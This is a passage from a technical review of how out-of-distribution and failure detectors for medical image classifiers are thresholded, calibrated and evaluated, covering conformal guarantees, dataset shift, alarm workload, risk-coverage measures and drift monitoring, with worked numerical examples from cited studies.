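where C is the cost of a miss in reviews and 99 is the number of ID images for every OOD image. At that threshold, borderline images include one OOD image for every C ID images, so reviewing them costs as much as it saves. The usual 5% false-alarm rate is the best choice only if a miss costs about 32 reviews.

The best threshold also depends on the share of images that are OOD, which a hospital rarely knows. If one image in 1,000 were OOD and a miss counted as much as 20 reviews, the best threshold would have a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and catch only 30% of OOD images. Like net benefit, the formula treats every miss as equally harmful. It also assumes the hospital knows the miss rate for the OOD images it will receive.

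### One threshold for every kind of unfamiliar image

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a hospital has to use the same threshold for every kind of OOD image. To set a separate threshold for each kind, it would have to know which kind of OOD image it had before deciding whether the image was OOD.

The ODIN miss rates in the previous section come from a comparison of ODIN with SNGP on small photographs. SNGP trains the network to preserve distances between images, so that unfamiliar images stay far from familiar ones. Each detector was tested with two thresholds, one that flagged 5% of ID images and one tuned on a separate OOD collection so that the detector's false-alarm and miss rates there were equal.

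| Detector and threshold | False alarms | Objects and animals missed | Scenes missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 5% of ID images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, tuned on other OOD images | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, 5% of ID images | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, tuned on other OOD images | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Tuning on other OOD images cut ODIN's misses on images of house numbers from 50.9% to 17.0%, but nearly quadrupled its false alarms. Images of objects and animals were the hardest for SNGP to detect but the easiest for ODIN. The miss rate on one kind of OOD image is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on another.

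#### AUTC

The measure that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose alongside AUROC is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under false-alarm curve + area under miss curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. It is 0 if every ID image scores 0 and every OOD image scores 1, and 0.5 if the scores are random. If one detector gives all ID images 0.1 and all OOD images 0.9, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, both have a perfect AUROC, but their AUTCs are 0.10 and 0.49.

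The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average OOD score. AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between the two averages, and it can look good even when the detector misses a group of OOD images. If a detector gives every ID image 0.1, 90% of OOD images 1.0 and the other 10% a score of 0, its AUTC is also 0.10, but it can't catch that 10% without flagging every image. In the experiment with photographs, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN on objects and animals (0.26 against 0.34), but missed over three times as many of them at a 5% false-alarm rate.

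Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge other limits. AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and it favors scores near 0 and 1 even if a user would prefer the score to be the probability that an image is OOD. It also changes when a developer rescales the scores. Squaring scores of 0.6 and 0.9 lowers the AUTC from 0.35 to 0.28, although the detector can still make the same decisions. This is awkward for energy scores and Mahalanobis distances, which need rescaling before AUTC can be computed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend also reporting both error rates at one fixed threshold chosen without the OOD images used in the test.

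### Does it help to tune on unfamiliar images?

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared ways to choose a threshold for 24 detectors on small photographs. They wanted the detectors to flag images the classifier gets wrong, whether ID or OOD, so the results apply only indirectly to OOD detection. They used nine "threats": three sets of new classes, three corruptions and three adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on ID images alone, or on ID images plus examples of that threat, the other eight, or all nine.

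Tuning on ID images plus the threat the detector would face worked best. A hospital can do this for wrong files or a known artefact, but not for a disease nobody has anticipated. Adding the other eight threats instead did not help. When Dang and colleagues compared the best version of each approach, ID images alone did better on one summary measure and about equally well on another. In one example they examined closely, the mixture of threats spread the scores so widely that the threshold chosen for it fit the test threat poorly.

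The measure that the developer optimises also matters. Tuning for the F1 score set the threshold so low in 116 of 864 runs that the detector rejected every test image. Dang and colleagues also used the g-mean, which avoids this:

g-mean = √[detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Choosing the threshold by g-mean ignores how common OOD images are. For the bell-curve detector, this gives a false-alarm rate of 12%. If 1% of images are OOD, that rate is the best choice only if missing one is as bad as 99 unnecessary reviews.

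### What a conformal guarantee promises

A conformal method turns the percentile rule into a guarantee about false alarms. The developer sets aside n ID images for calibration. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a version that gives each new image x the value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

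To aim for 5% false alarms, the detector flags x if p(x) is 0.05 or less. With 99 calibration images, it flags x if at most four of them score at least as high as x. A new ID image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This argument works for any OOD score, even one that can't tell OOD images from ID ones, because it only concerns false alarms on ID images.

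The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to describe how much the true rate varies from set to set. With 99 calibration images and a 5% target, it falls between about 2% and 9% for 90% of calibration sets. With 3,000 images, the range narrows to about 4.4–5.7%. They also propose stricter versions of the method, which keep the false-alarm rate within its limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these generally catch fewer OOD images.

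Claiming a lower false-alarm rate requires more calibration images. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images are too few to claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. Even if the developer sets the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores, there is a 22% chance that the true rate is above 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 independent images. Several images of one patient don't count in full because they aren't independent.

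### When the ordinary images change

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the calibration images together with the new ID images, the scores would give no clue to which set each image came from. Images from a new hospital can violate this assumption even if the hospital's own radiologists would call none of them unusual.

In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) test a detector that looks for synthetic chest X-rays, made by image generators, rather than for OOD images in general, but uses the same conformal threshold. They calibrated it on 3,000 genuine films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), aiming for 5% false alarms. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of 2,297 new NIH films, but 59.4% of the genuine films (568 of 957) from a collection at Indiana University. A second model, built on a medical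 image encoder, wrongly flagged 15.9% of the same Indiana films.

With 3,000 calibration films, chance can't explain either figure. The Indiana films tended to score higher than the NIH films, so the two collections were not exchangeable. All the films were genuine, so every flag was clearly a false alarm. With an ordinary OOD detector, an evaluator could argue that it should flag films from another hospital as OOD, but a hospital still couldn't work with a detector that flagged 59% of its films.

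A much smaller change in scores can also do damage. If all the bell-curve detector's scores rose by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false alarms would give 13%. A rise of one standard deviation would give 26%. If the scores fell by one standard deviation, false alarms would drop to 0.4%, but the detection rate would fall from 75% to 37%. The AUROC would stay at 0.95 in every case, because the scores of ID and OOD images shift by the same amount. The fall is more dangerous than the rise because staff are less likely to report too few alarms than too many.

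The false-alarm rate can also change when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a detector flags 2% of ordinary chest films and 32% of films with pacemakers. If 10% of the calibration films show pacemakers, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. At a heart clinic where half of the patients have pacemakers, the rate would be 17%, even with the same scanner. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same weakness in conformal methods for diagnosis. Their guarantee failed when the researchers changed only how common each label was in the test set.

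### Separate thresholds for separate classes

A single threshold can flag some kinds of ID image far more often than others, even at the hospital where the developer set it. If 95% of the calibration images are healthy and the other 5% show a known disease and have higher OOD scores, a threshold that flags 5% of all images could flag every diseased image and no healthy ones.

Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem in mouse liver slides, which drug companies use to check for toxic effects (*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*). Their system labels each pixel as healthy tissue, one of several known lesions, or OOD. To test it on unfamiliar findings, they kept dying cells and faults in staining or processing out of the training data. They then compared a single Mahalanobis distance threshold with a separate threshold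 for each predicted class.

| Error | Single threshold | Class-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesion labelled OOD | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| OOD finding labelled as a known lesion | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Lesion or OOD finding labelled healthy | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| Healthy tissue labelled abnormal | 0.32% | 0.35% |

Separate thresholds kept far more known lesions in their own class, but mislabelled more unfamiliar findings. Graf and colleagues accept this trade-off because known lesions are more common, and because a pathologist should look at abnormal tissue whatever its label. The trade-off would be riskier in a diagnostic classifier that reports its results automatically, because it could report an unseen disease as a known one.

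Setting a separate threshold for each class doesn't solve the problem of changing ID images. Some healthy liver tissue had less glycogen, a stored sugar, than most of the training tissue, and the system labelled part of it OOD. Each class also needs its own calibration images, and it may be hard to find enough for a rare lesion.

### Resetting the threshold on local images

One remedy is to recalibrate by choosing a new threshold from local images. This controls false alarms if the calibration images resemble later ones, but it can't restore detection if the detector also ranks the new images less accurately.

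Shahriyar and colleagues separated these two problems by compressing NIH films and synthetic films as JPEGs at quality 75. With the original threshold, the detector flagged 98.7% of the synthetic films but also 82.0% of the genuine ones, so the high detection rate meant little. After recalibration on compressed genuine films, false alarms fell to 6.5%, but detection fell to 48.6%. Compression had raised the scores of both groups and made them overlap more, reducing the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.841.

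Two studies report similar limits for diagnostic cut-offs, rather than OOD thresholds. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, tested networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, on photographs from other collections. They reset each cut-off using the diagnoses for 10% of the new images (48 to 70 images). Specificity, the share of healthy eyes classified correctly, rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609, so the average of the two rose only from 0.616 to 0.639.

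The other study shows how a summary AUROC can hide the problem. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) fixed a cut-off for detecting atypical or malignant growths on breast slides. In the original collection, 48–53% of benign slides fell below it. At a hospital in Granada with a different make of scanner, only 0–7% did, depending on the model, so the system would have sent nearly every benign slide for review. Yet the AUROC averaged over benign, atypical and malignant slides fell only from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86. The AUROC for separating benign from atypical slides was just 0.45–0.60, so close to chance that no cut-off could have separated the two groups well. Recalibrating on 100 local slides didn't restore the original performance.

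Some conformal methods are meant to avoid local recalibration by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes these methods as an option under covariate shift. They need at least some calibration images that resemble the new ones, and Hernandez and colleagues' study may have had none, because a simple classifier could perfectly tell apart small patches of the two sites' slides, even when the patches showed only fat.

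#### How many labels does it take?

Resetting an OOD detector's false-alarm rate requires ordinary local images but no diagnoses. Ideally, someone checks that none of the images are OOD. If nobody checks and 1% are OOD, the effect on the bell-curve detector is small at a 5% target. The true false-alarm rate becomes 4.3%, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 73%. At a 1% target, the true false-alarm rate becomes 0.6%, and the detection rate falls from 50% to 42%. Measuring the detection rate requires local OOD images, which are scarce.

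Recalibrating the threshold on new images also makes the detector treat them as ordinary. If the classifier reads films from a new scanner badly, recalibration removes the warning without correcting the errors. The hospital therefore needs to check the classifier against diagnoses or expert outlines before it recalibrates.

*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) tested software that outlines 12 organs on CT scans, resetting the threshold for each organ so that the software would not leave out too much of it. With 25 labelled local scans, a method whose guarantee holds on average produced a meaningful threshold for nine organs, while two stricter methods did so for six and two. The paper suggests testing a workflow that uses about 25 local scans for six of the organs and manual review for the rest. The study covered one model and one new site and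 did not measure the cost of labelling, so 25 scans is a starting point for a trial rather than a general rule.

### How much work the alarms create

Suppose a department receives 400 chest films a day and has time to check about 20 alarms. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms a day, which the department could just manage. At the rates Shahriyar and colleagues found on the Indiana films, the same threshold would produce 64 false alarms a day with the better model and 238 with the other. The department could limit the workload by checking only the 20 highest-scoring films each day, but any OOD film ranked lower would go unchecked.

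A very high detection rate can bring many false alarms, even when the hospital stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, tested TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer and is designed to reject slides of other cancers. With one network, its OOD score had an AUROC of 0.949, but catching 99% of the other cancers meant flagging 39% of the lung slides. If 10 slides in 1,000 came from other cancers, pathologists would have to check about 386 lung slides to find them.

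The benefit of that work depends on how common OOD slides are. In one test of TRUECAM without its OOD filter, half of the patients had other cancers. The system's answers included the true diagnosis for 47.8% of patients, against a target of 95%. This is about half the target, as expected when no available answer is right for half of the patients. If only 1% had other cancers, the same reasoning gives about 94%. The average would then hardly show the problem, although each of those patients would still be at risk of a wrong diagnosis.

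To allow for OOD slides that get past the filter, TRUECAM can also leave more cases undecided between the two lung cancers. This keeps its error rate near the target, but pathologists have to read those cases as well.

Reviewers' answers can help correct the detector as it runs. The system that Ye and colleagues tested sends up to 5% of images to a doctor, and on one skin collection most of the improvement in AUROC came from the first 1%. The system chooses these images by finding the score that best splits all recent scores into a low group and a high group. The benchmarks contained many OOD images, which makes this split easier to find. In a hospital where 1% of images are OOD and scores follow the two bell curves, the split would fall near the middle of the ordinary images' scores, and the doctor would mostly see typical cases.

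Researchers rarely measure the workload directly. Graf and colleagues expect their system to save time because pathologists could quickly confirm the areas marked healthy and concentrate on the rest. But they did not time any pathologists, leaving that for a later study. On six slides from untreated animals, most false alarms were at the edges of the tissue or smaller than a cell nucleus, and simple software rules could remove many of them.

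## Whether flagged images are the ones the classifier gets wrong

When a radiologist checks a flagged image, the check prevents harm only if the classifier's answer was wrong. OOD tests measure whether a detector flags images with an unfamiliar source or content, which is only indirect evidence that it flags the classifier's errors. When researchers compare the flags with those errors, the detectors that are best at finding OOD images often do worse than plain softmax confidence. The clearest exception is a disease that was not in the training data, because the classifier has no correct label for it.

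### OOD labels and error labels

An OOD label depends on the image and on what the evaluator counts as out of distribution. An error label records whether a particular classifier gets the image wrong, so retraining the classifier can change the error labels but not the OOD labels. Failure detection means flagging the images the classifier gets wrong, whether they are ID or OOD.

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 images:

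| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| OOD | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Without a detector, the classifier gets 130 of the 1,000 images wrong, or 13%. A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1.0, flags only the 100 OOD images. This removes 40 of the errors but leaves 90 among the 900 accepted images, an error rate of 10%. The classifier read 60 of the 100 flagged images correctly.

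Suppose a confidence score also rejects 100 images. The classifier got 70 of them wrong (45 ID and 25 OOD) and 30 right (25 ID and five OOD). That leaves 60 errors among the remaining 900 images, or 6.7%. The score is a poor OOD detector because it catches only 30 of the 100 OOD images.

The share of all errors that a perfect OOD detector can catch is

share caught = πq / [πq + (1 − π)e]

where π is the share of images that are OOD, q is the classifier's error rate on them, and e is its error rate on ID images. In the example this is 0.04/0.13, or 31%. If only 1% of images were OOD, with the same error rates, it would be 4%.

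### How many errors a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, used small photographs to measure whether flagged images are the ones the classifier gets wrong. They used three collections as ID images and paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks. They tested all 27 pairings on two networks. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

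With new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of just under 93% of the classifier's errors. It caught a smaller share with altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

Even the figure for new classes makes OOD detection look better than it is, because it depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test set. If a classifier gets 6.3% of ID images wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the classifier's errors when half the test images show new classes, but only 14% when 1% do.

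Guérin and colleagues also show how arbitrary the OOD label can be. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. As they raised the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If an evaluator labels the first step OOD, the detector is supposed to reject all of those images, including the four-fifths that the network classifies correctly, but if the evaluator labels it ID, the detector is supposed to accept them all, including the fifth that the network gets wrong. Error labels avoid this choice because they depend only on whether the network classified each image correctly.

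The choice of label also changed which detector looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in pairs across all 54 combinations of OOD set and network. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest possible boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. It caught the largest share of the classifier's errors, but did not stand out in this way at catching OOD images.

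Detectors of this kind usually treat every training image as an example of safe input, including those the classifier gets wrong. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77% on average, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

### Measuring the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of images the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the example with 1,000 images, both detectors have a coverage of 90%, with selective risks of 10% and 6.7%. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage. The area under the curve, the AURC, is the average of these risks, so a lower AURC is better.

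Errors don't have to count equally. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the total loss on accepted images divided by the number accepted, where the loss can be any measure. If a missed cancer has a loss of ten and a false positive has a loss of one, a system that accepts 100 images, with one missed cancer and five false positives among them, has a selective risk of 0.15.

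In an example with ten images, the classifier gets two wrong. Score A ranks these errors first and last in confidence, while score B ranks them fifth and sixth.

| Coverage | Selective risk, score A | Selective risk, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 70% | 14% | 29% |
| 80% | 13% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
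| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Average (AURC) | 30% | 15% |

A hospital that wants to automate 90% of its readings should choose score A, which has half the risk of score B at that coverage, even though score B has half the AURC.

#### Why Jaeger and colleagues chose the AURC

Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for evaluating failure detection:

- The evaluation should use a single measure that works for any confidence score and accounts for any effect of the method on the classifier.
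- The test should include many realistic causes of error, not only new classes.
- If the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, the test should use those errors instead of OOD labels.

Failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. It does not meet the first requirement, because some methods change the classifier as well as the confidence score. A method that makes the classifier worse can raise its failure AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

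Jaeger and colleagues found a milder case with ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. On two collections of photographs, ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had a lower (better) AURC on both collections, with 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3% on the harder one.

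#### The AUGRC alternative

A year later, Jaeger co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. In the ten-image example, score A's most confident answer is wrong, and that one error accounts for nearly all of its AURC.

They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, including rejected ones. They call this the generalised risk, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC. For errors that all count equally, it depends only on the classifier's accuracy and the failure AUROC:

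AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)²

In the example, both scores have an accuracy of 80% and a failure AUROC of 0.5, so both have an AUGRC of 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The AUGRC is half the probability that, of two random images, the classifier gets both wrong, or gets only one wrong and that one has the higher confidence.

When Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets. In one comparison, the method with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking scored better on AURC because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the reference labels.

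A hospital can't use the AUGRC to decide which score is best at its own coverage, as the tie between scores A and B shows. Traub and colleagues recommend the AUGRC for comparing methods in general and selective risk for judging a system at a particular threshold.

### Plain softmax confidence is hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores from several research fields on six datasets. The medical dataset was Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The others included wildlife-camera photographs and images of house numbers. The researchers concluded that no published method beat softmax confidence, with or without dropout, across the whole range of tests.

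Camelyon17 shows that this doesn't hold for every dataset. These are the AURCs with a conventional network:

| Confidence score | Original hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| ConfidNet | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.4% | 21.8% |

Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses that option as its score. It was best at the original hospitals but much worse than softmax at the new one. ConfidNet was slightly better than softmax at both, though results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs. ConfidNet did much worse on the wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 14.3% compared with 6.2% for softmax. A hospital could reasonably choose ConfidNet if it also beat softmax on the hospital's own images, but without such a test softmax is the safer choice.

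New classes gave different results. In these tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the ID images that the classifier got wrong. A standard OOD test rewards a score for accepting those images, while a failure test would have mixed ordinary errors with new classes. Scores designed for OOD detection did best when the new images were very different from the training images, but results were mixed for more similar classes. With a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax in one test on small photographs (an AURC of 21.9% against 23.8%) but worse on animal species left out of training (36.0% against 26.7%).

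Rounding may also have made softmax look worse than it is in some published comparisons. When a network is very confident, a computer can round many top probabilities to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked by confidence. For one network and one set of photographs, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the failure AUROC of softmax from 0.859 to 0.949.

### Medical tests of both tasks

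#### Rulers and annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations. They then used images with these artefacts as the OOD set, 478 in all. For one network, they found these AUROCs, averaged over five training runs:

| Score | Skin, finding rulers | Skin, finding errors | Breast, finding annotations | Breast, finding errors |
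|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |

On breast images, the Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax at finding annotations, but barely better than guessing at finding errors. On skin images, the gap between the two methods in finding errors was 0.02 with one network and 0.04 with another. Even the best figures for finding errors are low, so a hospital using softmax would still accept many wrong answers. The in-distribution test sets were small, with roughly 140 skin images and 55 breast images.

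The researchers then edited the artefact out of each OOD image and ran the classifier again. Sometimes the answer was correct only when the artefact was present. When they rejected images by softmax confidence, such answers made up a larger share of the OOD images that remained. An artefact can raise the network's confidence by resembling a pattern that the network associates with a diagnosis. A failure test counts these answers as successes, but they would become errors if staff began to use rulers for different kinds of patients.

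#### Unseen tissue and misread slides

In their pathology tests, Oh and colleagues argue that a detector should flag every image of an unseen class, but flag a corrupted image only if the classifier gets it wrong. Flagging all corrupted images would penalise a classifier for coping with them. On breast tissue, as described earlier, ViM was best at finding unseen tumour types and softmax was best at finding errors. Their tests on bowel tissue show a smaller trade-off. These results are for a ResNet-50 network first trained on unlabelled tissue images:

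| Detector | AUROC, unseen tissue types | Rejection ratio, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.818 | 58.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.921 | 55.5% |
| ViM | 0.914 | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.878 | 49.4% |
| Ensemble of four networks | 0.873 | 62.0% |

In this test, a laboratory would lose little by choosing k-nearest neighbours over softmax. AUROC on unseen tissue would rise by 0.10, while the rejection ratio, where higher means better detection of errors, would fall by 2.5 percentage points. However, the errors came from artificial damage, and slides from another hospital might give a different result.

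#### A detector that recognises scanners

A detector can use features from a network other than the diagnostic classifier. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, started with a network that sorts fetal ultrasound images by the part of the body in view. They also trained networks to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's weight group. They then built detectors from each kind of network using eight uncertainty methods.

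Detectors built on the scanner network were the best at recognising images from other sites with nearly every uncertainty method. But when the researchers used the same scores to decide when the body-part classifier should decline to answer, scores from the body-part classifier itself generally led to higher accuracy on the accepted images. Wong and colleagues suggest that the classifier can still be right about an image from a different dataset, even though it was less accurate at the other sites.

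### Combining the two kinds of score

Because feature scores and softmax catch different images, Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both. When they rejected images with the Mahalanobis distance first and softmax second, the remaining answers were more accurate and artefacts influenced fewer of them. But the combination also rejected more images than either score alone, so part of the gain may come from classifying fewer images.

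In the example with 1,000 images, the perfect OOD detector could remove its 100 images and the confidence score could then remove the 70 ID images it rejected before. That would leave 45 errors among 830 images, or 5.4%. This is better than the 6.7% for the confidence score alone, but radiologists would have to read 170 images instead of 100. A fair comparison would reject 170 images with the confidence score alone, too.

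*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for systems with two scores and two thresholds. The test counts every accepted OOD image as an error, even if the classifier labels it correctly. One measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 score any pair of thresholds can reach. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly labeled, and recall is the share of all ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

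At the thresholds in the example, the F1 score is 0.90 for the perfect OOD detector, 0.87 for the confidence score and 0.91 for both together. By this measure the OOD detector does better than the confidence score, although it leaves more wrong answers among the accepted images. The ranking reverses only because this F1 score counts correct answers on OOD images as errors. Counting them as errors is reasonable for a knee film but not for a chest film from a new scanner.

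Adding a second score can never lower DS-F1, because the evaluator can always set that score's threshold to accept every image. The evaluator also chooses the thresholds using the test labels, which a hospital can't do. In tests on everyday photographs, Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding an OOD score to softmax clearly helped with far-OOD images but helped very little with near-OOD ones. Many medical hazards, such as a new disease in a familiar organ, are near-OOD.

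Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for feature information that helps softmax find errors. They found that much of what feature scores measure is how clearly an image belongs to one class, which softmax already reflects. Their detector, CANARY, first removes the main directions of variation from the features. It then measures the distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this with softmax:

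trust = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

Here s_m compares the image's softmax confidence with that of correctly classified validation images, and s_r does the same for its distance. Both run from 0 to 1 and are higher for more typical images, and w is a weight chosen on ordinary images. If w is 0.8, an image with values of 0.9 and 0.05 gets −0.68, while one with values of 0.6 and 0.6 gets −0.51. The first image has the higher confidence, but the system would reject it first because its features are unusual for its class.

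CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 tests with shifted photographs, and it needed no OOD images for tuning. The comparison used excess AURC, which is a classifier's AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at its accuracy. The improvement was small where softmax already ranked errors well. Shin and Kim report no medical tests, so whether CANARY would help with an unfamiliar scanner or disease is still unknown.

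### The case for flagging OOD images anyway

When an image shows an unseen disease, any answer that names a single known class is wrong, so the image is both OOD and misclassified. If all 100 OOD images in the first example showed unseen diseases, a perfect OOD detector would remove 100 errors with 100 alarms, and no failure detector could remove more errors with the same number of alarms.

A failure test can miss the danger of an unseen disease if the classifier gives each finding its own probability. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, for which the classifier has no label, and none of the findings it does know. If the classifier correctly reports all the findings it knows as absent, a test that checks each label records no error, even though the patient gets a false all-clear. An evaluator should therefore also judge whether the report would mislead a doctor.

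Error labels are also scarce in practice. Guérin and colleagues point out that researchers can compute them easily on existing labelled datasets, but a hospital with a new scanner has no such dataset, so an expert has to diagnose each image first. At a 5% error rate, collecting the 140 errors suggested earlier for each hazard means diagnosing about 2,800 patients. OOD labels can often be read from the image file, which records the scanner and the view.

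A correct answer on an invalid image may also be luck. If a classifier with two equally likely labels guesses on 100 invalid images, about 50 answers will be right. No detector can distinguish the lucky guesses from the others, so even an excellent one would have a failure AUROC of about 0.5 on these images. If a detector rejected all 100, as it should, a failure test would count about 50 of those rejections as false alarms.

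Guérin has since helped make the case for using both kinds of detector. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested them on software that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. The OOD detector checked simple properties such as brightness and the amount of edges, and the failure detector checked the network's internal values. On ordinary test images, each caught errors on about 4% of all images, but the OOD detector wrongly rejected 15.0% of images and the failure detector 6.6%.

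On images with mild artificial noise, the software made errors on 31.9%. The OOD detector caught all of these errors, while the failure detector caught errors on only 3.9% of images. Dario and colleagues see this as a reason to run an OOD detector first, since damage to an image can also disrupt the values that a failure detector relies on. But the OOD detector caught every error by rejecting almost every image, including nearly all of the 68% that the software had handled correctly. That would be sensible for the strongest noise, where the software failed on 82% of images, but with mild noise a hospital would lose mostly correct results.

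### Choosing what to flag

What a detector should flag depends on what happens after an alarm. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a detector by its OOD performance if it is meant to notice changes in the incoming data, and by the accuracy of the results it accepts if it decides which patients' images go to a doctor. A referral system should therefore aim to flag the images the classifier gets wrong when they come from a known scanner, or from a new one on which the labels still apply.

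Wrong files and unseen diseases need a different rule, because a person should see them whatever the classifier predicts. Some images could belong in either group, such as an example from Oh and colleagues in which bowel tissue turns up in a prostate biopsy. The bowel tissue may not change the prostate diagnosis, in which case the detector should flag the image only if the classifier misclassifies it. If the tissue would change the patient's treatment, the detector should always flag the image.

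An evaluator can combine these rules by deciding for each test image whether a person should see it. Suppose 20 of the 100 OOD images in the first example are knee films, the other 80 are chest films from a new scanner, and the classifier gives five of the knee films an answer that counts as correct. The detector should then flag 135 images: the 130 errors and those five knee films. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 OOD images, which include 45 of the 135 and 55 chest films that the classifier read correctly.

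## Watching for shift after deployment

A detector that scores one image at a time can miss a change that affects a hospital's images as a whole. Drift monitoring compares a batch of recent images with a reference batch to look for such changes. An alarm means the images have probably changed. It doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate, so someone still has to check its accuracy.

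### Why single images can hide a shift

Suppose a classifier was validated on a set of patients, half of them women, and is then used at a clinic where 90% of patients are women. Every film from the clinic resembles many films in the validation set, so a detector that checks films one by one has no basis for flagging any of them. If the classifier is less accurate for women, its error rate at the clinic will still be higher than it was in validation. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, call this change in patient mix a subgroup shift.

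A new scanner can also change images too little to notice one at a time, but enough to shift the average OOD score of a large batch. Suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new scanner raises every score by 0.2. A threshold that used to flag 5% of images now flags 7%, which staff would probably not notice. But the average score of 500 images has a standard deviation of only about 1/√500, or 0.045, so a rise of 0.2 is more than four standard deviations and stands out clearly.

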